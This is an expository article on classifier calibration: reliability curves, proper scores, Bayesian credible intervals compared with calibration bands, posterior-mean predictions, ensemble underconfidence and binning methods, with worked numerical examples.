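# Reliability curves and calibrated credible intervals for probabilistic classifiers

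## What calibration means, and the two intervals a Bayesian classifier gives

A probabilistic classifier gives each case a probability for each possible outcome, whereas an ordinary classifier gives only a label. A spam filter might give an email a 0.93 probability of being spam, and a clinical model might give a patient a 0.04 probability of dying within a month. A decision based on that 0.04 could be wrong if 12% of such patients die. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the events occur. The usual check is a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against predicted probability, with a diagonal line where the two agree.

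Bayesian models make calibration harder to check because they give a distribution of probabilities for each case. The interval from this distribution is easy to confuse with the uncertainty band around the reliability curve.

### The definition

Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let f(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to a case with features x. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value p that it gives,

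P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p.

If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on fifty days, calibration requires rain on about forty of them, and the same match at every other probability the forecaster uses. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) quote a similar explanation that the UK Met Office once gave the public in their survey, *Classifier Calibration*. A dry day after an 80% forecast does not make the forecast wrong, because an 80% chance of rain leaves a 20% chance of a dry day.

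A single forecast cannot show whether a classifier is calibrated. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that one case with predicted probability 0.7 always misses, by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it does not, whereas ten such cases match the prediction exactly if the event happens in seven of them. The true probability of rain on a given Tuesday is also never observed. People can observe how often an event happens in a group of cases, and the definition of calibration groups cases by predicted probability alone.

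The calibration curve, the left-hand side of the equation above, is the true event frequency as a function of p. It is unknown, and the reliability curve is an estimate of it from data.

Calibration matters most when someone acts on predictions above a threshold. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed event, the best rule is to act when the predicted probability exceeds 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. This rule is best only if 80% of the cases predicted at 0.8 turn out to be events.

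### The forecaster who always gives the base rate

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a forecaster gives a 0.3 probability of rain every day, whatever the conditions. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 0.3, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

The base-rate forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give events higher probabilities than non-events. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen event has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half. The base-rate forecaster's AUC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

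Two standard scores respond to both qualities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Some authors sum the squares over both outcomes, which doubles the score. The log loss is minus the average natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It has no upper limit, so one event that happens despite a predicted probability near zero can dominate the average.

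Both are proper scores, meaning penalties whose expected value is lowest for a forecaster who reports the true probability. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true probability is q and the forecaster gives p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is smallest at p = q.

Here is the town's base-rate forecaster beside two invented ones. The "sorting" forecaster can tell days that will probably be dry from uncertain ones. The "timid" forecaster knows exactly which days will be wet but always gives probabilities close to one half.

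| Forecaster | Probabilities | Calibrated? | AUC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.3 every day | yes | 0.50 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Sorting | 0.1 on half the days (10% wet), 0.5 on the rest (50% wet) | yes | 0.74 | 0.170 | 0.509 |
| Timid | 0.6 before every wet day, 0.4 before every dry day | no | 1.00 | 0.160 | 0.511 |

The base-rate forecaster ranks last on both scores. The order of the other two differs between the scores, though by small margins, so proper scores are not interchangeable. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) decomposes the expected value of any proper score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus an uncertainty term that depends only on the outcomes. The base-rate forecaster has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination, so its expected score equals the uncertainty term.

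Relabelling the timid forecaster's 0.6 as 1 and 0.4 as 0 makes the forecasts perfect, but no such relabelling helps the base-rate forecaster. Weather forecasters have long made the same point, calling calibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution". Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution.

Calibration and accuracy are also separate qualities in classifiers with many classes. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) observes that a model that always returns the overall class frequencies is calibrated but has chance-level accuracy, while a model that puts all its probability on the most likely class can have the best possible accuracy and arbitrarily bad calibration.

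The base-rate trick also works on modern models. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) took an image classifier with 85% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories. They replaced its confidence in every prediction with one constant, its accuracy on held-out images. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 9.42 percentage points to 0.18, well below the 2.59 that a standard correction achieved, and accuracy did not change. However, the log loss more than doubled, from 0.65 to 1.45. A report with only the calibration error and the accuracy would have made the uninformative constant look like the best method.

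The opposite case, good discrimination with poor calibration, occurs in medicine. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on two million British patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. The NICE Framingham model had a slightly higher AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206. Choosing the model with the higher AUC would therefore mean selecting nearly twice as many men, based on overestimated risks.

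### More than two classes

A single probability determines the whole prediction when there are two classes. Calibration has more than one definition when there are three or more, because the prediction is then a vector, such as (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) over classes 1, 2 and 3.

- Full calibration requires that, among all cases with exactly this vector, 40% belong to class 1, 30% to class 2 and 30% to class 3. Formally, P(Y = k | f(X) = s) = s_k for every vector s and class k.
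- Class-by-class calibration looks at one class at a time. Among all cases with 0.4 for class 1, whatever their other two numbers, 40% must belong to class 1, and likewise for every class and value.
- Top-label calibration, also known as confidence calibration, looks only at the highest probability. Among all cases whose highest probability is 0.4, the top class must be the right one 40% of the time, whichever class it is.

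As *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) notes of this same vector, the top-label condition guarantees something about the 40% and nothing about how the remaining 60% divides. Full calibration implies the other two conditions. Class-by-class calibration does not imply top-label calibration, as a small data set from Silva Filho and colleagues shows. It has forty cases in four groups of ten:

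| Prediction | Cases in class 1 | Cases in class 2 | Cases in class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2 | 7 | 1 |

The predictions are calibrated class by class. The classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.4 in twenty cases, and 3 + 5 = 8 of them, or 40%, belong to that class. The other columns work out the same way. The predictions are not top-label calibrated, because the highest probability is 0.4 in the first two rows but the top class is right in 3 + 4 = 7 of those twenty cases, or 35%. They are not fully calibrated either, since the counts in the first row are 3, 4 and 3 instead of 4, 3 and 3.

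Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, give an example in which top-label calibration holds but is badly misleading. A model predicts disease 1 with probability 0.6 for half its patients, and is right for 20% of them. It predicts disease 2 with probability 0.6 for the other half, and is right for all of them. Overall accuracy is 60%, which matches the model's confidence, but 0.6 is wrong for both groups. Gupta and Ramdas propose grouping cases by predicted class as well as confidence. They reserve the name "top-label calibration" for this stricter condition, while much of the literature, including Lane's review, uses it for the looser one.

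Full calibration is the ideal, but with even four or five classes, too few cases share a vector of predicted probabilities to verify it. In practice, people break the problem into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a case belongs to class 2 or whether the top class is correct, and draw a curve for each. The two-class curve is therefore the basic tool for both two-class and multiclass problems.

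### What a Bayesian classifier produces

An ordinary fit ends with one best value for each of the model's parameters. A Bayesian fit ends with a probability distribution over the parameters, the posterior. With parameters β and training data D, Bayes' rule gives

p(β | D) ∝ p(β) · p(D | β),

where p(β), the prior, expresses what values were plausible before the data, and p(D | β) is the probability of the data under those values. Software usually represents the posterior by draws: a few thousand complete sets of parameter values, in which the more plausible values turn up more often.

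Each posterior draw is a complete classifier, so it gives every case a probability. In logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, a draw of β turns a patient's features into a score η, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−η)). Suppose five draws give one patient the scores −4.2, −3.7, −3.4, −3.1 and −2.6. The corresponding probabilities are 0.015, 0.024, 0.032, 0.043 and 0.069, and their average, 0.037, is the posterior mean probability. Applying the formula to the average score, −3.4, gives the plug-in estimate, 0.032, which ignores the spread of the scores. The two estimates usually differ a little, and which one to plot on a reliability diagram is a separate question.

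With thousands of draws, we can estimate a 95% credible interval for the patient's probability, which runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the draws. In *Progression to the mean*, Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026) calculate this interval for "Sam", a 61-year-old with a heart attack, using a model of death within thirty days that they fitted to 500 patients, 27 of whom died. They approximate the posterior with a normal distribution instead of using draws. With a flat prior, which favours no parameter value over another, Sam's posterior mean probability is 0.036 and the 95% credible interval is 0.011 to 0.085. With a prior that pulls the coefficients towards zero, the interval is 0.019 to 0.099. The interval therefore depends on the model and the prior as well as the data.

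The interval also expresses uncertainty about a probability, not about whether Sam will live or die. A larger training set would narrow it, perhaps to 0.034–0.038, without making Sam's outcome any more certain.

The non-Bayesian counterpart of a credible interval is the confidence interval. If researchers repeatedly drew new training samples and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. A 95% credible interval contains the unknown value with 95% posterior probability, given the one sample at hand. The two intervals can coincide numerically. Sadatsafavi and Riley note that with a flat prior and a normal approximation, the usual confidence interval is also an approximate credible interval. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses the neutral term "uncertainty interval"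 for both. One of its examples is CRASH, an online tool for patients with head injuries, which gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability, with an interval of 0.477 to 0.693.

### One case's interval and the band on the curve

Sam's interval is for P(Y = 1 | x), the probability given one particular set of features. The band around a reliability curve is for P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p), the event frequency among everyone with the same predicted probability, even if their features differ, so it isn't an interval for any one person's probability. Riley and colleagues show such a band for a model of breast cancer recurrence. Among women with a predicted risk of 0.8, the 95% band runs from 0.78 to 1.00, which includes 0.8. Among women with a predicted risk of 0.2, it runs from about 0.25 to 0.45, so the model probably underestimates that group's risk.

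Extra training cases narrow Sam's interval, whereas extra test cases narrow only the band. The band can also be called credible if a statistician builds it by Bayesian methods, so the word does not distinguish the two.

The reason that one can be good while the other is bad lies in an average. Cases with the same predicted probability p may have quite different probabilities of their own, and calibration requires only that these average to p. A calibrated classifier, as *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) puts it, may give (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) both to an easy case and to a hard one. Medical statisticians have a name for the stronger property, in which the prediction is right for every combination of features. They call it strong calibration, and Van Calster and colleagues call it utopian. (In machine learning the same phrase often means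 full calibration over several classes, which is a much weaker demand.)

A classifier can have a good reliability curve and bad credible intervals. A Bayesian version of the base-rate forecaster has one parameter, the event rate, with a uniform prior. After training on 10,000 patients, of whom 3,000 have the event, it gives every new patient a probability of 0.30 with a 95% credible interval of 0.291 to 0.309. Suppose that half the patients carry a marker that raises their risk to 0.5, and the other half have a risk of 0.1. About 30% of another 10,000 test patients will have the event, so the reliability curve is a single point on the diagonal with a narrow band. But no patient's interval contains that patient's risk of 0.1 or 0.5.

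The model's figure of 0.30 is the right risk for a patient about whom nothing is known. An "individual" risk always depends on which features one takes into account, a difficulty that philosophers call the reference class problem. But this does not justify giving the same figure to a patient whose marker is on the chart.

In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer at each of several training-set sizes and applied them to the same 100 patients. When only the random training sample varied, with 10,000 patients in each, the middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates spanned 0.04 on average. When the type of model, the way of measuring the predictors and the hospital that supplied the training data also varied, the span averaged 0.39 and reached 0.99 for one patient. Discrimination and calibration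 over the whole test set hardly changed. A credible interval from one fitted model reflects uncertainty due to the limited training sample but treats the other choices as settled, so it can be narrow even when reasonable models give the same patient very different risks.

A classifier can also have good credible intervals and a bad reliability curve. Suppose the same one-parameter model is trained on only 20 patients, every patient's true risk is 0.30, and by chance 9 of the 20 have the event. The posterior mean probability is 10/22, or 0.45, and the 95% credible interval runs from 0.26 to 0.66. The model gives every new patient these same numbers, so every interval contains the true risk. Among 10,000 test patients, however, about 3,000 have the event, so the reliability curve is a single point at 0.45 on the horizontal axis and 0.30 on the vertical, with a band of roughly 0.29 to 0.31.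 The diagram correctly shows that the classifier is clearly miscalibrated. The wide interval, a result of the small training set, indicated that an error this large was possible, and the large test set measures it.

All 10,000 intervals in this example contain the true risk, but with a worse training sample they would all have missed it, because they come from the same parameter. Their 95% is a posterior probability given the one training sample. Measuring how often such intervals contain the true risk would require many training samples and a fresh fit to each, because one fitted model counts as a single trial no matter how many patients it is tested on.

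## Choosing which probability to plot

A reliability diagram uses one predicted probability per case, but a Bayesian classifier gives thousands, one for each posterior draw. One could plot their average (the posterior mean probability) or the plug-in estimate. One could also plot the probabilities from a single draw, or overlay separate curves for many draws. Overlaying the curves is tempting because their spread looks like an uncertainty band.

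The choice of which probability to plot can visibly change the curve, even with the same fitted model and outcomes. The posterior mean is the best default, though the argument for it depends on the model being correct.

### Why the posterior mean is calibrated when the model is right

Let X stand for everything known when the prediction is made: the training data and the new case's features. If the prior and the model describe how the data arise, the posterior mean probability g(X) is the probability of the event given X. Now collect all the situations in which g(X) equals some value p. They may involve different training sets and different features, but the event has probability p in every one of them, so it has probability p across the whole collection:

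P(Y = 1 | g(X) = p) = E[P(Y = 1 | X) | g(X) = p] = E[g(X) | g(X) = p] = p.

The proof does not work for a plug-in estimate or a single draw, because neither equals P(Y = 1 | X).

Li (2007), in *Bayesian Classification and Regression with High Dimensional Features*, proves the same result for long runs of independent experiments. Each experiment draws new parameters from the prior and then draws data using those parameters. Among experiments whose predicted probabilities fall between any two limits, the fraction in which the event occurs converges to the average prediction. The guarantee therefore holds on average over both the prior and the data.

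An older version covers a forecaster who gives a probability each day and learns from the outcomes. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated, meaning that calibration holds with probability one under the forecaster's own prior. Oakes (1985) then proved that no prior guarantees calibration for every possible sequence of outcomes. Suppose it rains on exactly those days when the forecast probability of rain is below 0.5. The forecaster is then badly miscalibrated. This can happen even though the forecaster's prior gave that sequence of weather a probability of essentially zero.

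Even with the right model, one data set can give a curve off the diagonal. The model in the previous section that trained on 20 patients predicted 0.45 for everyone when the true risk was 0.30, although its assumptions were correct. Such errors cancel over many training sets with rates drawn from the prior. Within a single data set, they cancel only if the data depend on many separate parameters, as in the next example.

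### An example with ten trials

Suppose 11,000 biased coins have true rates of heads spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we toss each one ten times. Every count from 0 to 10 is equally likely, so about 1,000 coins show nine heads. With a uniform prior, which is correct here, the posterior mean for a coin with k heads is (k + 1)/12. For nine heads it is 10/12, or 0.833. If we toss those 1,000 coins once more, about 833 will land heads.

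The raw frequency, 0.9, is also the plug-in estimate, because it is the rate with the highest posterior density. It is too high, since about 70% of the coins with nine heads have a true rate below 0.9 and got nine heads partly by luck.

Now give each coin one random draw q from its own posterior. A coin's true rate and its draw are two independent values from the same distribution, so their roles are interchangeable. A coin with true rate θ gets 10θ heads on average, so its draws average (10θ + 1)/12. Swapping the roles, the coins with a draw of q have an average true rate of

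(10q + 1)/12.

A draw of 0.9 therefore corresponds to a true average of 0.833, a draw of 0.1 to 0.167, and a draw of 0.5 to 0.5. The reliability curve is a straight line with a slope of 10/12, above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. Although the model is exactly right, this is the pattern of an overconfident classifier, one whose probabilities are too close to 0 and 1.

Plotting more draws does not help. With 200 draws, all 200 curves lie close to the same tilted line, because the randomness of individual draws averages out over 11,000 coins. This looks like strong evidence against the model, even though the model is correct, and adding more coins brings the curves even closer together. Only more tosses per coin would move them close to the diagonal. With n tosses the slope is n/(n + 2), which is 0.98 for 100 tosses.

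The table shows the three options for these coins, with the Brier score for predicting the next toss.

| Probability given to each coin | Example of a prediction | Average true rate at that prediction | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.181 |
| Plug-in (raw frequency) | 0.900 | 0.833 | 0.183 |
| One posterior draw | 0.900 | 0.833 | 0.194 |

Someone who knew every true rate would score 0.167. The posterior mean and the raw frequency rank the coins in the same order, so their scores differ only because of calibration. A single draw also changes the order, so its discrimination is worse as well.

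The problem is largest in models that give each patient, hospital or product its own parameter and have little data on each. If thousands of training cases share a few parameters, the draws barely differ, and plotting one curve per draw does little harm.

### What fails when the model is wrong

Suppose the coins' rates cluster around 0.2 instead, following a Beta(2, 8) distribution, while the model still assumes they are uniform. The average true rate for coins with k heads is then (k + 2)/20. For coins with five heads, the model predicts 0.50 and the average true rate is 0.35. For the rare coins with nine heads, it predicts 0.83 and the average is 0.55. More tosses would shrink this error, because the data would outweigh the prior. After 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, the model would predict 0.899 and the average true rate would be 0.893.

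If the model has the wrong form, such as a straight-line effect where the real effect is curved, more data concentrates the posterior on the best of the wrong models, and its uncertainty shrinks as if that model were true. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) notes that Bayesian posteriors have calibration guarantees only when the model is well specified. It proposes a different posterior, which weights models by how well they predict as a mixture. This posterior's predictions become calibrated as the data grow if some average of the available models can reproduce the process that generated the data, but generally not otherwise.

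The guarantee can also fail because the analyst leaves something out of X. Li simulated a data set with 10,000 features and 200 training cases and kept only the ten features that correlated most strongly with the class. A Bayesian model that ignored this selection gave 263 of the 2,000 test cases a probability of 0.9 or more for class 1. These predictions averaged 0.945, but only 59.3% of the cases belonged to class 1. Many of the chosen features had correlated with the class by chance.

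Li corrected this by also conditioning on the fact that the other 9,990 features had correlated too weakly to be selected. No test case then had a predicted probability above 0.9. Some overconfidence remained, as 100 cases with an average prediction of 0.735 had an event rate of 0.620. Li attributes this to a sampler that did not fully explore the posterior. Errors in computing the posterior can therefore also harm calibration, even when the model and the information are right.

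### Why averaging pulls logistic predictions towards 0.5

In logistic regression, the plug-in estimate and the posterior mean differ because the curve from score to probability is S-shaped. For a patient with an average score of −3.4, the plug-in estimate is 0.032. A score one unit higher gives 0.083 and a score one unit lower gives 0.012. These two average 0.048, which is above 0.032 because the rise is much larger than the fall. Above 0.5 the curve bends the other way, so averaging lowers the probability.

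If the posterior distribution of the score is roughly normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average probability has no exact formula. David MacKay's approximation, from 1992, is

posterior mean ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m = μ/√(1 + πσ²/8) and π is the number 3.14….

The formula divides the score by a factor that grows with the uncertainty. With μ = 2 and σ = 1, the plug-in estimate is 0.881 and the approximation gives 0.845, which agrees with direct numerical integration to within 0.001. A score of zero doesn't change, and for a given σ, scores further from zero change more. As the training set grows, σ shrinks and the two estimates converge.

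Averaging pulls predictions towards 0.5, not towards the event rate. If the event is rare, nearly every prediction is below 0.5, so averaging raises nearly all of them.

### What the choice changed in a medical data set

Whether the difference matters depends on what people do with the prediction. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose risk is at least z. If treating someone who will have the event is worth one unit, this threshold implies that a needless treatment costs z/(1 − z) units. The expected net benefit of treating a patient with risk π is

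π − (1 − π) · z/(1 − z) = (π − z)/(1 − z).

This is linear in π, so when π is uncertain, only its posterior mean matters. The best rule is to treat when that mean is at least z.

Sadatsafavi and Riley tested this on GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments. Of the 40,830 patients in their data set, 2,851 (7.0%) died within thirty days. They drew 500 training sets of each size (250, 500 and 1,000 patients), fitted a logistic regression with seven predictors to each set, and tested it on the patients left out. They used four priors, from a flat one to a "Bayesian ridge" prior, which pulls coefficients towards zero by an amount that the data determine. They measured the model's net benefit minus that of the better simple policy (treat everyone or treat no one), divided by the death rate.

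With 500 training patients and a threshold of 2%, the plug-in estimates scored 0.0253, averaged over the four priors, and the posterior means scored 0.0303. This is a 19.5% gain from a low base. The absolute gain of 0.005 is equivalent to correctly flagging about 3.5 more deaths per 10,000 patients, with no increase in needless treatment. At a threshold of 10%, the absolute gain was again about 0.005, but the score was much higher, so the relative gain was 1.5%.

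Sadatsafavi and Riley also estimated how many training patients the plug-in method would need to match the posterior mean fitted on 250 patients. At the 2% threshold, it would need 520 under the flat prior, 327 under the Jeffreys prior (a standard weak prior) and 295 under the Bayesian ridge. Under the flat prior, the plug-in model did worse than treating everyone, while the posterior mean did better. The posterior mean's advantage was smaller with more data and with priors that shrank the coefficients toward zero.

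In a second set of simulations with invented data, the posterior mean improved the score at low thresholds but slightly lowered it at the highest one. With a flat prior and 2.5 events per predictor, the score at the highest threshold fell from 0.095 to 0.082. This may be because the decision argument assumes that the prior is right, and none of the four priors matched the distribution that generated the coefficients.

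For a reliability diagram, the more relevant result is a trade-off between two measures of calibration. The observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) is the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities. The calibration slope comes from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the predictions. Both should equal 1, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. The plug-in estimates with a flat prior had an O/E near 1, because ordinary logistic regression makes O/E equal 1 on its training data, but their slope was far from 1. Posterior means improved the slope but moved O/E away from 1. In the simulated data sets with few events per predictor, O/E fell by about 0.05 and the slope improved by a similar amount.

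Using the posterior mean pulls predictions towards 0.5. This corrects overfitting, but it also raises the total predicted risk when the event is rare. On a reliability diagram, the posterior-mean curve will tend to have a better slope than the plug-in curve but sit slightly too low. Sadatsafavi and Riley advise readers not to fixate on the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E), since the posterior mean gives up some accuracy in the total for better individual predictions. That advice is reasonable when the model will guide treatment decisions, but less so when a hospital uses the predictions to plan how many beds it needs, because the total matters most there.

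For Sam, the 61-year-old from the previous section, the flat prior gives a plug-in risk of 0.032 and a posterior mean of 0.036. Both are well inside Sam's 95% credible interval, and the study found that the coverage of such intervals was close to 95%. With the Jeffreys prior, the two estimates are 0.036 and 0.040, so the choice between them would decide Sam's treatment at a threshold of 4%. However, the prior mattered more than the averaging. Across the four priors, the posterior mean ranged from 0.036 to 0.048, while averaging never changed the estimate by more than about 0.004.

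### Why an average of calibrated models is underconfident

Deep ensembles seem to be a counterexample to the case for averaging. A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks with the same design, trained separately from different random starting points. It predicts the average of the networks' probabilities, which many researchers treat as a rough approximation to a posterior mean. If each network is calibrated, the average generally is not.

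For example, two forecasters predict rain, one from a barometer and one from a satellite image. Each source either shows a sign of rain or does not, and the four combinations are equally common. The chance of rain is 0.9 with both signs, 0.5 with one and 0.1 with neither. The barometer forecaster says 0.7 when the barometer shows the sign, because the chance is then 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half, and says 0.3 otherwise. The satellite forecaster does the same with the image, so both are perfectly calibrated.

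The two forecasters' average is 0.7 when both signs are present, but it rains on 90% of those days. When neither sign is present, the average is 0.3, and it rains on 10% of those days. The average is underconfident, meaning too close to 0.5, because it does not account for the extra evidence provided by the forecasters' agreement. It is still a better forecast than either forecaster's own, with a Brier score of 0.19 against 0.21 for each.

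Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove this in general for two classes. They define a score that subtracts the Brier score a calibrated classifier would expect from the one it actually gets:

DC = E[(Y − p)² − p(1 − p)].

The score is zero for a calibrated classifier, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For an equally weighted average,

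DC of the average = average DC of the members − 2V,

where V is the variance of the members' probabilities around their mean, averaged over cases. If every member has a DC of zero and any two of them disagree, the average has a negative DC. For the two rain forecasters V is 0.02, so the DC of the average is −0.04.

Wu and Gales (2021) show in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that, for any number of classes, an ensemble's confidence in its top class cannot exceed its members' average confidence in their own top classes. Ensembles are usually more accurate than their members, so if the members' confidence matches their accuracy, the ensemble is usually underconfident.

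Experiments support the theory. Rahaman and Thiery trained 30 networks on small subsets of each of three image data sets, and the averaged predictions were consistently less confident than those of the individual networks. This improves calibration when the networks are overconfident, as modern networks often are, and worsens it when they are calibrated or underconfident. Two common approximations to Bayesian averaging also worsened calibration in networks trained with mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images and tends to produce underconfident networks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 3.34 to 5.49 percentage points with SWAG, which samples weights from a normal distribution fitted during training. It rose from 4.92 to 9.05 with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network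 at each prediction.

In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) trained ensembles of 100 networks on simulated climate data to predict the El Niño cycle up to 24 months ahead, in four categories from La Niña to El Niño. The individual networks were well calibrated. Averaged over all forecast ranges, each ensemble was more accurate than any of its members, but its calibration error was higher than that of almost all of them, mainly because its short-range forecasts were underconfident.

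McAfee and Barnes corrected this with temperature scaling, which raises each predicted probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature T below 1 makes the predictions more extreme. They chose T for each forecast range on separate validation data, and the ensembles' calibration error fell to within the range of their members' errors. The same method fully corrects the rain forecasts with a temperature of 0.39, which turns 0.7 into 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.1 and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

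Calibrating each network separately and then averaging brings the underconfidence back, so Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging first and then calibrating. With small training sets, this roughly halved the calibration error on a range of benchmarks compared with a standard ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, also found clear benefits from choosing one temperature for the whole ensemble, across image, graph, table and text tasks. They applied the shared temperature before averaging but chose it by the quality of the averaged prediction, and this performed about as well as averaging first.

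### How both results can be true

Averaging calibrated members produces an underconfident result, but the posterior mean is calibrated under the right model because the individual draws it averages are not calibrated. In the coin example, a single draw has a Brier score of 0.194, while a calibrated classifier with the same predictions would have an expected score of 0.167. The draw's DC is therefore 0.028, which means it is overconfident. The posterior variance V averages 0.014, and averaging many draws lowers DC by 2V, or 0.028, to exactly zero.

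The average needs enough draws. With S draws, the remaining DC in this example is 0.028/S, which is negligible for the few thousand draws that Bayesian software normally produces but not for five or ten.

Deep ensembles are different because a network that is calibrated on its own already gives probabilities that account for its errors, so averaging over the disagreement between networks accounts for those errors twice. The rain forecasters were also calibrated before averaging. Bayesian reasoning would condition on both signs at once and predict 0.9, rather than average the forecasts.

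For a model that predicts by averaging its members' probabilities, the reliability curve should show the averaged probability, since that is the prediction people will use. If the curve shows underconfidence, the remedy is to recalibrate the average. Plotting a single member instead would show the calibration of a different and usually less accurate classifier.

### Why the predictions must come from held-out data

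All of this assumes that the outcomes on the diagram were not used to fit the model. If they were, even the posterior mean can look wrong, and a bad estimate can look perfect. Among the coins with nine heads in ten tosses, the posterior mean is 0.833 but the observed frequency in those same tosses is 0.9, so the correct model seems underconfident. Using the raw frequency as the estimate gives an exact match, although 0.9 is too high for the next toss.

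The simplest solution is a separate test set. When data are too scarce for that, leave-one-out prediction predicts each outcome from a model fitted to all the others. In the coin example, these predictions are exactly calibrated. When a coin's other nine tosses include eight heads, the prediction is 9/11, or 0.818. This happens for 9,000 tosses from the 1,000 coins with nine heads, all of them heads, and for 2,000 tosses from the 1,000 coins with eight heads, all of them tails. The event frequency is 9,000/11,000, which is also 0.818.

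In *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) recommend leave-one-out predictions, especially for flexible models and small data sets. Refitting a Bayesian model thousands of times, once for each left-out case, is usually too slow, so they suggest Pareto smoothed importance sampling. This method fits the model once, then reweights the posterior draws for each case, giving less weight to draws that fitted that case's outcome well. It also smooths the largest weights so a few draws do not dominate the result.

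For a yes-or-no outcome, the reweighting without the smoothing can be done by hand. In the previous section, five draws gave one patient probabilities of death of 0.015, 0.024, 0.032, 0.043 and 0.069, with a mean of 0.037. Suppose this patient was in the training set and died. Weighting each draw by one divided by its probability of death gives an average of 0.028, so the patient's own death had raised the prediction to 0.037. If the patient survived, the leave-one-out probability still rounds to 0.037, because one more survivor is weak evidence when most patients survive. The method becomes unreliable when removing a single case changes the posterior a lot, as often happens when each case has its own parameter. In that situation, refitting the model without groups of cases is safer.

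A held-out case should be excluded from every step that uses outcomes. Li points out that researchers who choose features on the full data set and cross-validate only the final model can severely underestimate its error rate. The same applies to choosing a temperature on the test cases.

Säilynoja and colleagues also put each observation's posterior predictive mean on the horizontal axis of their calibration plots. They estimate the event frequencies with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve. They use the individual posterior draws to simulate outcomes for a band around the diagonal.

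## Drawing the reliability curve

Drawing a reliability curve requires one predicted probability for each held-out case, usually its posterior mean, and an estimate of how often the event happens at each prediction. If a forecaster uses only eleven values (0, 0.1 and so on up to 1), counting the outcomes at each value is enough. But most classifiers give nearly every case its own probability, such as 0.3127, and a single outcome, which is either 0 or 1, is too little to estimate a frequency. The usual solution is to pool cases with similar predictions, and the resulting curve depends on how they are pooled.

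### Binning step by step

The traditional method has four steps:

1. Sort the cases by predicted probability and divide them into bins, often ten.
2. Average the predictions in each bin. This is the point's horizontal position.
3. Divide the number of events in the bin by the number of cases. This is the vertical position.
4. Join the points, add the diagonal, and draw a histogram of the predictions underneath.

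Plotting each point at the middle of its bin instead of at the average prediction can make a calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. Suppose a disease is rare and the patients in the bin from 0 to 0.1 have an average prediction of 0.02. If the model is calibrated, about 2% of them have the disease and the point belongs on the diagonal at (0.02, 0.02). If it is plotted at 0.05 instead, it falls below the diagonal, as if the model overestimated the risk.

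The histogram matters because the curve doesn't show how many cases lie behind each part of it. When the observed frequency in a bin is near one half, its standard error is 0.22 for five cases and 0.007 for 5,000, so a point 0.2 away from the diagonal could be noise in the first bin but not in the second. Säilynoja and colleagues prefer a quantile dot plot, which has 100 stacked dots that each represent 1% of the predictions. Two dots above 0.7 mean that about 2% of cases had predictions that high.

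Bins can have equal widths or equal numbers of cases. Equal-width bins are easy to read and stay the same from one diagram to the next, but when most predictions are low, the upper bins may hold only a handful of cases. Equal-count bins give every point about the same precision, but they can be very wide where predictions are sparse. Among 1,000 mostly low-risk patients, the top bin of 100 might run from 0.15 to 0.90, which is too wide to show calibration near 0.5 for a doctor who treats at that threshold. Equal-count bins are usually the safer choice for estimating the curve as a whole, because the bin with the fewest cases adds the most error.

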